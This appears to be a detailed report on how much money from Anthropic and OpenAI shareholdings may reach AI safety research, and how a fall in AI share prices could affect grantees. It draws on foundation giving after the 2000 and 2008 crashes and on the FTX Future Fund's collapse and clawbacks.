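Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, but much larger holdings of AI shares have yet to be turned into grants. Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised charity shares worth about $360bn at the early December 2026 price. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $167bn at the end of 2025. A one-time grant of 1% of the total would give AI safety about $5bn, nearly three times what outside funders expect to give in 2026. But most of this money has not been assigned to a cause, and almost none of it has reached safety researchers yet.

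### Anthropic's fund, employees and founders

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8m Anthropic shares, or 5% of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a registered charity, which lets it switch between different forms of giving. But Anthropic can also change the fund's activities more easily than if the fund were a charity, because the law generally keeps a charity's assets in charitable use.

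In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. A month later there was still no timetable for paying anything out, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic's board has ultimate control. According to the company's prospectus, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic can appoint most of the directors. This offers some protection, since the trustees don't get richer if the fund holds on to its shares.

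The board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could first do this at $124.50 a share. The price reached $124.17 on the morning of 4 December. Passing the threshold would let the board add about 340m shares worth $42bn, making the fund 40% larger. If the price slumped just before reaching it, the fund would not get those shares, and the ones it already has would lose value.

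Employees are the second source. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23bn of stock at $95 a share, which would bring in another $53bn from the company. If a longer-serving employee withdrew a pledge of 1,000 shares, charities could lose 4,000, including the company's match.

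Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest pledge, but it is also the weakest. They hold about 1.69bn shares and have pledged 80% of them, but the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have not settled when they will give or to whom. The founders could fulfil their pledges without giving up control. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help to decide how the founders' controlling share votes.

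The table values each pool at three recent prices. The numbers of employee and matching shares are inferred from TechCrunch's estimates.

| Pool | Shares | At $73.85 (low of 25 November) | At $83 (listing price) | At $121.04 (close on 3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847m | $63bn | $70bn | $102bn |
| Employees' pledges | About 240m | $18bn | $20bn | $29bn |
| Company match | About 560m | $41bn | $46bn | $68bn |
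| Founders' pledge | About 1,350m | $100bn | $112bn | $164bn |
| Total | About 3,000m | About $220bn | About $250bn | About $360bn |

### The share price and the lock-ups

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17 and had slipped to $87.64 by 23 November. They hit a low of $73.85 on 25 November, according to both 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The shares still finished that day higher than they had started. 快科技 also reports the record close of $121.04 on 3 December.

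Between that low and the record close, the Public Benefit Fund gained about $40bn on paper, more than 20 times the external funding expected for AI safety in 2026. 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026) reported the shares at $123.93 soon after trading opened the next morning, and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported them at $114.44 about five minutes later. That drop reduced the fund's value by about $8bn.

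Prices this volatile are a poor guide to what charities will eventually receive. They swing partly because few of the shares can be traded. Reuters reported that the listing raised a total of $93.5bn. At $83 a share, that means Anthropic sold about 1.1bn shares, or 7% of the company. Trading in those shares sets the price used to value the rest.

Demand for Anthropic's shares should rise temporarily in December, because the company joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of price. In spring, selling could push the price down, because the lock-up that stops insiders from selling after a listing ends for most holders by 17 May 2027. It could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Employees who want to donate will then be able to sell their shares, but thousands of colleagues may be selling at the same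 time to buy houses. The founders' lock-up lasts until 18 November 2027 at the latest, though they can sell some shares around May.

The timing of a crash therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose an employee plans to give 10,000 shares worth $120 each. If the price halves in March 2027, before the employee can act, the gift shrinks from $1.2m to $600,000. If the price halves in August, after the charity has received and sold the shares, the charity still has its $1.2m.

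Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later, and US law sets no minimum payout. A fund that sells the shares immediately protects the money from a later crash, but charities could still wait years for it. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, told Pollard that he expected this younger generation to give quickly, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. The historian Benjamin Soskis also expects more urgency from AI donors than from earlier ones, but he added that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

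### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2bn of OpenAI equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8bn, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Such rights often lose value faster than shares when prices fall. The total has almost certainly grown since then, because investors have valued OpenAI more highly in 2026.

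The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41m in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1bn of grants in the eight months to December and has paid out several hundred million dollars. At that pace it would approve $1.5bn a year, still less than 1% of its assets. It is not classed as a private foundation, which in America would generally have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8bn for a foundation of this size.

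The foundation spends so little of its wealth that it could lose half of it without having to cut any grants. Its assets would fall to about $84bn, and spending $1.5bn a year would still use under 2% of them. The board could therefore choose to keep pass-through at zero.

The OpenAI Foundation may find it harder to raise cash if the AI market falls. It began 2025 with only about $14m on hand, so large grants presumably depend on selling shares or on money from OpenAI itself. Until OpenAI goes public, the foundation has to sell shares privately, and buyers are scarce in a slump. OpenAI would also have less cash to spare.

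The listing could be delayed. Reuters reported that many companies in the AI industry had already put off listings until 2027. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to a headline summary beside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Two months of flat revenue could make investors less willing to pay a price based on rapid growth, though they don't amount to a downturn.

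### How much is meant for AI safety

Anthropic's description of the Public Benefit Fund suggests that safety research won't be its main purpose. The company says it keeps research on safety and interpretability in-house because that work has commercial as well as public value. It mentions using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits and for payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. The fund could still pay for outside safety research, but safety groups would have to compete with very large needs. Paying 10m workers $1,000 each, for example, would cost $10bn.

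Anthropic's other recent gifts and commitments point the same way:

- $200m to study and address the effects of AI on jobs
- $150m for a scheme that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI
- $50m for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The company also gave $40m to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This gift is closer to AI safety, but it pays for political advocacy rather than research. The fund cannot use its shares for similar gifts, because Anthropic has ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving.

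The founders may be more interested in safety than the people who run the fund, since they started a company with that stated aim. But Dario Amodei presented the 80% pledge in an essay where he worried about extreme concentration of wealth, which is an argument for giving to poor people or displaced workers. Employees' priorities are harder to guess. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking their donations, and some of these have close ties to effective altruism, which also shaped much of the AI safety field.

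The OpenAI Foundation funds safety mostly through a programme called AI Resilience, one of three it lists as its first priorities. In June it was finalising over $130m of grants under this programme, not all of it for safety research. If it made all of these grants, they would account for about 13% of the $1bn it has approved. Manifund's guess of $250m for 2026 implies a larger share.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants for other purposes are easier to trace. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125m for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50m. The foundation is also working with the Rockefeller Foundation on a $50m project to improve city services. These three programmes come to about $225m, compared with $130m for resilience.

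### Forecasts of the money to come

Ransohoff's range for giving to all causes is $37bn to $100bn a year, or 10% to 27% of about $370bn in wealth. Even the lower figure is ambitious. Private foundations typically give away 5% a year, which would come to $18.5bn, and giving at the OpenAI Foundation's current pace would come to about $3bn.

Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) estimates how much of this money would reach AI safety, strictly defined. His model starts with the value of the shares, then accounts for how much the holders can sell, how much of that they give away each year, and what fraction of their giving goes to safety. In the base case, which Chuzeville calls a scenario rather than a forecast, yearly funding rises from $0.41bn in 2027 to $6.84bn in 2028 and then stays about level until 2035.

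Nearly all of the jump comes from the model's assumption that Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation will both become able to sell large amounts of stock in 2028. The founders then supply $3.68bn a year from a pool of $78.3bn, and the foundation $3.17bn a year from a pool of $221.5bn. The table shows how both forecasts change if the assumptions about prices or timing are wrong. The delayed-listing rows assume that the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing until it can sell its shares on the stock market.

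| Case | Ransohoff: all causes, per year | Chuzeville: AI safety in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $37bn | $6.84bn |
| Both companies' valuations halve | $18.5bn | $3.4bn |
| OpenAI lists too late to help in 2028 | About $15bn | About $3.7bn |
| Both | About $7bn | About $1.8bn |

The delay is less likely to matter than the table suggests, because the foundation is already making grants without a listing. The founders' lock-up ends before 2028 whatever happens to OpenAI. At the 3 December price, their pledge is worth about $164bn, more than twice the figure in Chuzeville's July model, so it could fall by half and still be slightly above that figure.

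The assumption about how much of the giving goes to safety is shakier. In the model, the founders give 4.7% of their pool to safety each year, which would be nearly half of their donations if they gave away 10% of the pool annually. That is possible for people who have spent their careers on the subject, but they haven't promised it. The foundation would have to give safety $3.17bn a year, more than twice its current rate of giving to all causes. If both donors instead paid out 5% a year and put a tenth of that into safety, the field would get about $1.5bn a year, 78% less than in the model, even without a fall in share prices.

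The model also limits how much money the field can use each year, which makes a crash look less harmful. Chuzeville estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92bn in 2028, because it would not have enough skilled people and good projects. Roughly $20bn would pile up unspent by the end of 2032, and the field could not absorb a full year's donations until 2033.

On those figures, halving both valuations would not change what safety groups spend through 2032, provided that the donors kept the unspent money for them and it held its value. The published totals are consistent with the field's capacity growing by a little under 60% a year after 2028. At that rate, donations of $3.4bn a year would exceed what the field could use until about 2031, and money left over from earlier years would cover the shortfall in 2031 and 2032.

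This result probably understates the danger, because the estimate of capacity looks too low. Outside funders expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026, twice the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028. Some of the gap comes from Manifund's broader definition of safety and from grants that cover several years, but safety groups have also become better able to absorb large sums. If the field could use $3bn or $4bn in 2028, safety groups would feel a halving of valuations almost at once. The model also starts from $220m of funding in 2025, where Manifund counted about $570m, so the actual increase in 2028 would be less than sixteenfold.

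### Money in budgets and money in hopes

Very little of today's safety budget depends directly on these shares. The OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250m is about 14% of the external funding expected in 2026. Manifund's table has no entry for Anthropic's fund or founders, though some employees may already give through other funders in the table. If both pools became worthless, present budgets would directly lose roughly that 14%, but all of the funding in Chuzeville's projection for 2028 would be lost.

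A safety group that hopes for donations and doesn't get them is harmed only if it has already acted on that hope. Suppose two groups each have an income of $10m. One keeps its costs at $10m. The other uses its reserves to expand to $15m, expecting Anthropic employees to cover the difference from summer 2027. If the gifts never come, the first group can carry on as before, but the second has to cut its costs by a third, even though none of its existing donors has given less.

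Some organisations have already begun to act. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, raised investment this year to build a supply chain for the mobile phones that recipients need. That seems fairly safe, since the phones will be useful even if donations grow slowly. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

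The expectation of new donations affects AI safety mainly by leading Coefficient Giving to expand the field early. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends". If the new donations don't arrive, Moskovitz and Tuna will have less money left to support a larger field. Multi-year grants such as Redwood's will start to run out around 2028, when the new donors were expected to take over.

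## How foundations' giving changed in the crashes of 2000 and 2008

Moskovitz and Tuna's response to the 2022 slump is only one case, but tens of thousands of American foundations went through the technology crash that began in 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. As a group, they cut their grants by a much smaller percentage than their assets fell. But the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which held most of its money in one company's shares, as the OpenAI Foundation does now, made very deep cuts.

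### The 5% rule and averaging

US law requires a private foundation (usually a grant-making charity endowed by one family or company) to spend about 5% of its investments each year on grants and related costs. According to the IRS's *Minimum investment return*, the 5% applies to the market value of the foundation's assets minus any debt it took on to buy them, excluding assets it uses directly for charity. Foundations use a 12-month average, as the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains, so one bad week in the market hardly changes the figure. They can also count spending above the minimum towards later years' minimums.

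The rule does little to protect grantees in a crash, because the required amount falls with the foundation's assets. How fast grants fall depends more on how the foundation sets its own budget. If its assets halve and stay there, giving 5% of current assets would halve its grants immediately, while giving 5% of the average over the past three years would spread the same fall over several years.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
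|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Grants at 5% of current assets | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grants at 5% of the three-year average | 5 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Pass-through with averaging | – | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Averaging gives grantees two more years to adjust before the full cut takes effect. It costs the foundation an extra 2.5 in grants, or 5% of its remaining assets. It also slows the recovery in grants. If assets returned to 100 in year 3, the averaging foundation would give only 3.3 that year, while the other would again give 5.

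Robert Greenstein ran the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank that relied on foundations, and in 2003 he was worried about renewing its grants. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that when the grants had last come up for renewal, the foundations still had some good years to include in their averages, but now they would be averaging three bad ones (*Packard's Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert*, 2003).

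*Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (Lawrence and Mukai, 2010) cites a 2009 survey in which about four in five foundations set their grant budgets mainly according to their assets. Half of those used the previous year's assets, which delays a cut by a year but doesn't make it smaller. Only slightly more than a quarter used their average assets over two to five years.

### How much foundations cut

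Lawrence and Mukai worked for the Foundation Center, now part of the research organisation Candid, which collected figures from all American foundations. The table combines the Foundation Center's asset figures with the giving totals in the Giving USA Foundation's *Giving USA 2012* (2012), which leave out foundations run by companies. It converts assets into 2011 dollars using the inflation rates implied by the giving totals.

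| Year | Assets | Assets in 2011 dollars | Giving | Giving in 2011 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $486bn | $635bn | $24.6bn | $32.1bn |
| 2001 | $467bn | $594bn | $27.2bn | $34.6bn |
| 2002 | $435bn | $544bn | $27.0bn | $33.7bn |
| 2003 | $477bn | $583bn | $26.8bn | $32.8bn |
| 2004 | $511bn | $608bn | $28.4bn | $33.8bn |
| 2007 | $682bn | $740bn | $40.0bn | $43.4bn |
| 2008 | $565bn | $590bn | $42.2bn | $44.1bn |
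| 2009 | $590bn | $619bn | $41.1bn | $43.1bn |
| 2010 | $644bn | $664bn | $41.0bn | $42.2bn |
| 2011 | $646bn | $646bn | $41.7bn | $41.7bn |

The Foundation Center's own totals for foundation giving include company foundations and are about a tenth higher. They rose from $27.6bn in 2000 to $30.5bn in 2001, slipped to $30.3bn by 2003 and reached $31.8bn in 2004. In the 2008 crash, they rose from $44.4bn in 2007 to $46.8bn in 2008, and were back at an estimated $46.9bn by 2011.

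In the 2000 crash, foundations' assets fell by 10.5% between 2000 and 2002, and their giving fell by 1.4% between 2001 and 2003. The pass-through, which is the fall in giving divided by the fall in assets, was therefore 0.13. In the 2008 crash, assets fell by 17.2% in 2008 and giving fell by 3.0% over the next two years, a pass-through of 0.17. After adjusting for inflation, the cuts in giving were larger, and the pass-through was about 0.36 in the first crash and 0.27 in the second.

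Giving also fell later than assets. In the 2000 crash, giving peaked and bottomed out a year after assets did. After 2008, assets began to recover within a year, but real giving was still shrinking in 2011.

These totals understate the losses of a typical grantee, because new money kept arriving. Donors put $24.9bn into foundations in 2003, about 5% of foundations' total assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Comprehensive Look at 2003 Grant Making Shows Gifts of $30.3-Billion*. A charity that lost its grant from an old foundation couldn't count on getting one from a new foundation with other interests.

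Surveys of large foundations show deeper cuts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No More Wiggle Room* (2003) reports that the median value of grants approved by 121 foundations fell by 20.9% in 2002. Median assets in similar samples had fallen by 10% in 2001 and 9% in 2002, or about 18% altogether, so the pass-through was slightly above 1. Part of the difference is that foundations may pay an approved grant over several years, so payments fall later than approvals.

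Early estimates of a cut can also be far too high. The Foundation Center first estimated that giving fell 8.4% in 2009, which would have been a pass-through of about 0.5. A year later, figures in its *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) implied a fall of only about 2%. Similarly, a first estimate of a 2.5% fall in 2003 was later revised to 0.4%. If AI shares crash, the first reports of donors' cuts may be similarly overstated.

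### The Packard Foundation

David Packard, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, left his family's foundation $6.2bn of the company's shares and, before his death in 1996, encouraged the trustees to keep them. The foundation's assets reached $17bn in June 2000. After the crash, 87% of its assets were still in Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent, according to The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003).

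The table draws mainly on The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). The 2000 asset figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, and the 2000 grants figure comes from Education Week (2002).

| Year | Assets at year-end | New grants | Payments to grantees | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $13.1bn | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| 2000 | $9.4bn | $451m | No figure | No figure |
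| 2001 | $6.2bn | $455m | $463m | No figure |
| 2002 | $4.8bn | $229m | $406m (planned) | 160, cut to 100 by December |
| 2003 | No figure | $200m (budget) | About $410m (planned) | About 100 |

Packard's new grants fell by 56% between 2001 and 2003, after its assets fell by 63%, a pass-through of about 0.9. (The Daily Record puts grants in 2000 at $616m, which would make the cut about two-thirds.) But its payments fell by only about 11%, because it honoured every multi-year grant it had promised. Its planned payments for 2003 came to 8.6% of its assets, well above the legal minimum. A charity in the first year of a three-year grant therefore kept receiving its money, while one applying for a new grant was competing for less than half as much money as before.

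Packard's cuts were uneven. It kept its commitments to projects the founders had cared about, including a $230m, seven-year grant to a children's hospital and $32m in 2003 for a marine research institute. Arts funding fell from $15m in 2001 to $3.5m. A programme that helped charities run themselves better had awarded $43.8m in 2000, and Packard replaced it with $3m of help for its existing grantees. One consultant complained that the foundation had protected the family's favourites at the expense of work where its money made more difference.

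Grantees in unfashionable fields had the most trouble replacing the money. Packard had spent more than $20m on science teaching at 30 tribal colleges, and few other donors were interested in the subject. Greenstein's think tank was better placed because Packard supplied only 8% of its budget. But over two years it still lost all of Packard's support for its food stamp research, and left five of its 68 posts unfilled as it prepared for wider cuts.

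Most of the losses had already happened by the summer of 2002, when the Packard Foundation's trustees decided to halve its holdings in the two companies by the end of 2007. ProPublica's *David And Lucile Packard Foundation* lists assets of $8.55bn in 2024, about a third below the 1999 figure before adjusting for inflation, though the foundation gave away a lot of money in between.

The Ford Foundation was about the same size as Packard before the crash. It had roughly $14bn in 2000, about three-quarters of it in shares, but these were spread across many companies in America and abroad. Its assets fell to $11.3bn in 2001, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Sag* (2002), and to $9.3bn in 2002. Ford lost about 34% over the two years, roughly half of Packard's percentage loss.

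Excluding a one-off grant of $275.5m in 2001 to start a fellowship programme, Ford's giving fell by $42m in 2002, or about 7%, which is a pass-through of roughly 0.2. Ford planned to pay out 6% of its assets a year for the next three years, but had to cut its own costs to do so. Packard's new grants fell by half in 2002.

Diversification therefore halved Ford's loss and left it rich enough to absorb much of the rest. Holding mostly one company's shares doesn't always lead to losses, though. The McCormick Tribune Foundation had 90% of its money in the Tribune newspaper company, and its assets rose by more than 16% in 2002, while most other foundations lost money.

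### What foundations did in 2008 and 2009

Share prices fell faster in 2008. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 38.5% that year. *Taking a Big Hit* (2009), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, found that 60 big grantmakers lost a median of 28% of their assets. The Starr Foundation, which held a lot of stock in the failing insurer AIG, lost almost 57%.

Foundations expected to cut their giving deeply in 2009. The Foundation Center surveyed about 5,000 of the larger ones that January and received 1,243 usable answers, according to NonProfit PRO's *Close to Two-thirds of Foundations Expect to Reduce Their Grants in 2009*. About two-thirds did give less that year, but the total held up because many of them distributed well over the required 5% of their assets and others gave more.

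Independent foundations (those not run by companies or local communities) gave grants equal to 6.8% of their assets in 2009, the highest share the Foundation Center had recorded. The Center later revised the figure to just over 7%. In an autumn 2009 survey, nearly two in five foundations had drawn on their endowments to support their grants, and more than two-thirds had cut administrative costs. The Gates Foundation, the largest, raised its giving from about $2.8bn to $3bn.

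Individual foundations reacted very differently to large losses. The Ralph M. Parsons Foundation in Los Angeles lost about 37% of its assets and cut its grants from $19.1m to about $14m, a pass-through of 0.7, even though it budgeted on a five-year average. The MacArthur Foundation kept its giving at $260m even though its assets had fallen by about 24% in two years. Its president said it had held money back during the boom so that it could do this. Parsons worried, reasonably, that needs might be greater in three or four years, since nobody knew in early 2009 how long the slump would last.

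eJewishPhilanthropy's *Foundations Expect to Reduce Grants in 2009* (2009) reports the Foundation Center's warning that recently founded groups, and those looking for new funders, would find it especially hard to get grants. One reason is that foundations honour the grants they have already promised, which leaves less for new ones. After the 2000 crash, the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Gifts From Trusts Decline for First Time in Two Decades* quoted the head of a nonprofit centre who said that many large foundations had little new money to offer because they had already committed it to multi-year grants. By 2009 foundations had become reluctant to make large multi-year commitments.

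Some foundations made their grants more useful without increasing them. The Weingart Foundation kept its grants at about $40m but let some charities spend project grants on rent and electricity. An AI safety funder could similarly let a group that can't make its payroll spend a grant for computing power on salaries.

### What carries over to AI safety donors

Many AI safety donors don't have to follow the 5% rule, which doesn't cover Tallinn's personal fortune, corporate giving such as Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, or donor-advised funds. The rule gives limited protection in a crash anyway, because the legal minimum falls with the market. Foundations protected grantees in 2002 and 2009 mostly through voluntary measures, and safety donors could copy all of them. But donors outside the rule can stop giving completely, and a private foundation can meet its 5% while moving all its grants to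 another cause.

A living donor can also take longer to pay a pledge. The media owner Ted Turner had pledged $250m over five years to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. After his shares in AOL Time Warner fell from nearly $7.5bn to about $1.6bn, he announced that he would spread the payments over several more years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt-Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities* (2002). Spreading the $250m over ten years, for example, would cut the group's annual payment from $50m to $25m. Turner's own foundation halved its grants after his 79% loss, a pass-through of about 0.6, and said it would consider no new requests the following year.

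Living donors can add money when an endowment shrinks. Bill and Melinda Gates gave their foundation $2bn early in 2001, and its assets grew by 10% that year while most other foundations' assets fell. Good Ventures' increased giving in 2022 is another example. David Packard had died before his shares crashed, so his foundation couldn't ask him for more.

Many of the older foundations also wanted to last forever, which gave them a reason to protect their endowments. Ford's investment chief wanted a return of 5% a year after inflation so that the foundation could keep its value while paying out the minimum. A donor who intends to spend everything has less reason to cut grants. In the middle of the first crash, Atlantic Philanthropies, which had recently decided to give away all its money within about 15 years, planned to raise its grants from $333m to about $400m a year.

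The national pass-through of 0.1 to 0.4 is probably too low for AI safety. New foundations with money from many industries kept those national totals up, whereas much of the new money safety groups expect comes from AI. Packard and Turner are better guides for donors who hold mostly AI shares. Their giving suggests a pass-through of 0.6 to 0.9 for new grants within a year or two, and a smaller, later fall in payments. That is a guess based on two donors, and it wouldn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation while it spends less than 1% of its assets a year.

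If the AI market fell, young safety groups would be most at risk, as young charities were in 2009. BlueDot's rapid grants to individuals and new organisations cost only about $3.5m, or 0.2% of the external funding expected in 2026. Donors would save almost nothing by cancelling such grants, but they could easily do so because nobody has yet promised the money to next year's applicants.

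## The collapse of FTX and what it did to safety grantees

Many young safety groups lost a major funder almost overnight in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The bankruptcy ended the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that had opened less than nine months earlier. FTX had stolen billions of dollars from its customers. A donor's losses on AI shares would not involve theft, so a downturn would repeat only part of what happened to FTX's grantees.

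### How large the Future Fund became

Most of the fund's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund planned to distribute at least $100m in 2022, and perhaps up to $1bn, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132m. AI accounted for 76 of these, worth about $20m, or 15% of the money. Effective altruism groups and work on pandemics and other catastrophes each received more than AI.

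The fund gave money away unusually fast. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about, and it typically approved or rejected their choices within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, at an average of less than $200,000 each. One regrant was $95,000 to set up Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and another was $250,000 to repeat a well-known survey of AI experts.

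By the time it failed, FTX had given or promised more than $530m to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times count cited in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Of that, $500m was an investment in Anthropic, which left about $30m for all the others. Open Philanthropy made $62m of technical AI safety grants in 2022, so FTX had reached roughly half that level in its first year as a funder, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work.

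Berger later wrote that Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. When the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future giving to that work by more than half. Most of the money people were counting on had not yet been paid out, as is the case with Anthropic's pledges today.

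### The failure and the unpaid grants

Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and exposed an $8bn hole in FTX's accounts (Grigera Naón, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, 2026). The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

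In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the team could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. This was much worse for grantees than the Packard Foundation's cuts after 2000. Packard halved new grants but kept paying old ones, so grantees usually had a year or more to adjust.

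Some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Individuals were especially exposed. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth mentions an acquaintance who had quit a job and moved to another country, assuming that FTX's money would always be there.

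Of the fund's first 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and those 119 totaled about $2m. Another donor could have replaced them all for less than the cost of one large grant, but it was hard to find the recipients and judge their work quickly.

### How clawbacks work

When a company goes bankrupt, administrators take charge of its estate, meaning everything it still owns, and use it to repay the people it owes. They can also demand the return of money that the company paid out before it failed. For a grantee, such a clawback works roughly as follows:

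1. The administrators list the company's past payments. FTX's lawyers found more than 1,200 charitable donations.
2. They check the dates. US bankruptcy law generally lets them go back two years, which covered every grant the Future Fund had made. Payments in the last 90 days, in this case since mid-August 2022, are easier to recover because the administrators may not need to prove fraud.
3. For older payments, they argue either that the company intended to cheat the people it owed or that it was insolvent and received too little in return.
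4. They ask the recipient for the money, and can sue if it refuses. FTX's administrators had until November 2024 to do so.

Even an honest recipient can generally keep a payment only to the extent that it gave fair value in exchange, and a charity normally gives its donor nothing. Anthropic, by contrast, had given FTX shares in exchange for its $500m investment, so Anthropic kept the money and the estate kept the shares.

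The rule keeps the customers whose money FTX stole from having to pay for the charities' work, though it seems harsh on the charities. A reader of Elizabeth's essay argued that individuals deserve more leniency than nonprofits, because a freelancer could have sold her time to someone else, whereas a charity that spends a $500,000 gift on cancer research has only done what it exists to do. The reader underrates the harm to the charity, which would have to repay the $500,000 out of other donors' gifts.

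Suppose a donor promises a safety group $1m for a project. The group has received $600,000 and spent $500,000 of it when the donor stops paying. If the donor has run short of money, the group still has $100,000 and needs another $400,000 to finish. If the donor is a bankrupt fraud and the estate recovers the full $600,000, the group has to find $1m: $500,000 to complete the repayment and $500,000 for the rest of the work.

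### What grantees paid back

The estate had collected about $70m from more than 50 nonprofits by mid-2024 without suing any of them, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*. Its lawyers began with the largest gifts and decided that the smallest weren't worth the cost of recovering. Even so, many people with grants below $50,000 had received letters demanding repayment.

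| Recipient | Received from FTX or its founder's circle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8m in 2022 | Paid the estate an equal amount |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5m in 2022 | The estate sought a subpoena for its records |
| Stanford University | About $5.5m | Said it would return the gifts |
| ProPublica | $1.6m of a promised $5m | Agreed to return the money |
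| Alignment Research Center | $1.25m | Returned it in 2024, less its costs |
| Elizabeth, a freelance researcher | $33,000 | Kept what she had spent; planned to give away the rest |

Effective Ventures, which then housed several of the main effective altruism organisations, made by far the largest known repayment. According to its *EV updates*, its British and American charities paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Some of the money repaid had originally come from FTX, and other donors had agreed to let their gifts cover the rest. If the examiner's $70m includes this payment, the other nonprofits paid less than $900,000 each on average.

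Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects, which included the careers charity 80,000 Hours, into independent organisations. Sharing one legal entity had made it easier to start new projects, but it also meant that a claim over one project's grant could threaten the money of all the others.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, received the largest known FTX gift to a group focused on AI safety. FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a court in October 2023 for permission to demand information about the payments and any contracts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The recipient of a subpoena for records has to spend money on lawyers and staff time to answer it, even though the subpoena isn't a demand for repayment.

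Fortune (2023) reported that most of Stanford's money was for pandemic research. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, was to use its grant for reporting on the same subject. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, set aside its full $1.25m without waiting for a demand. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of the law.

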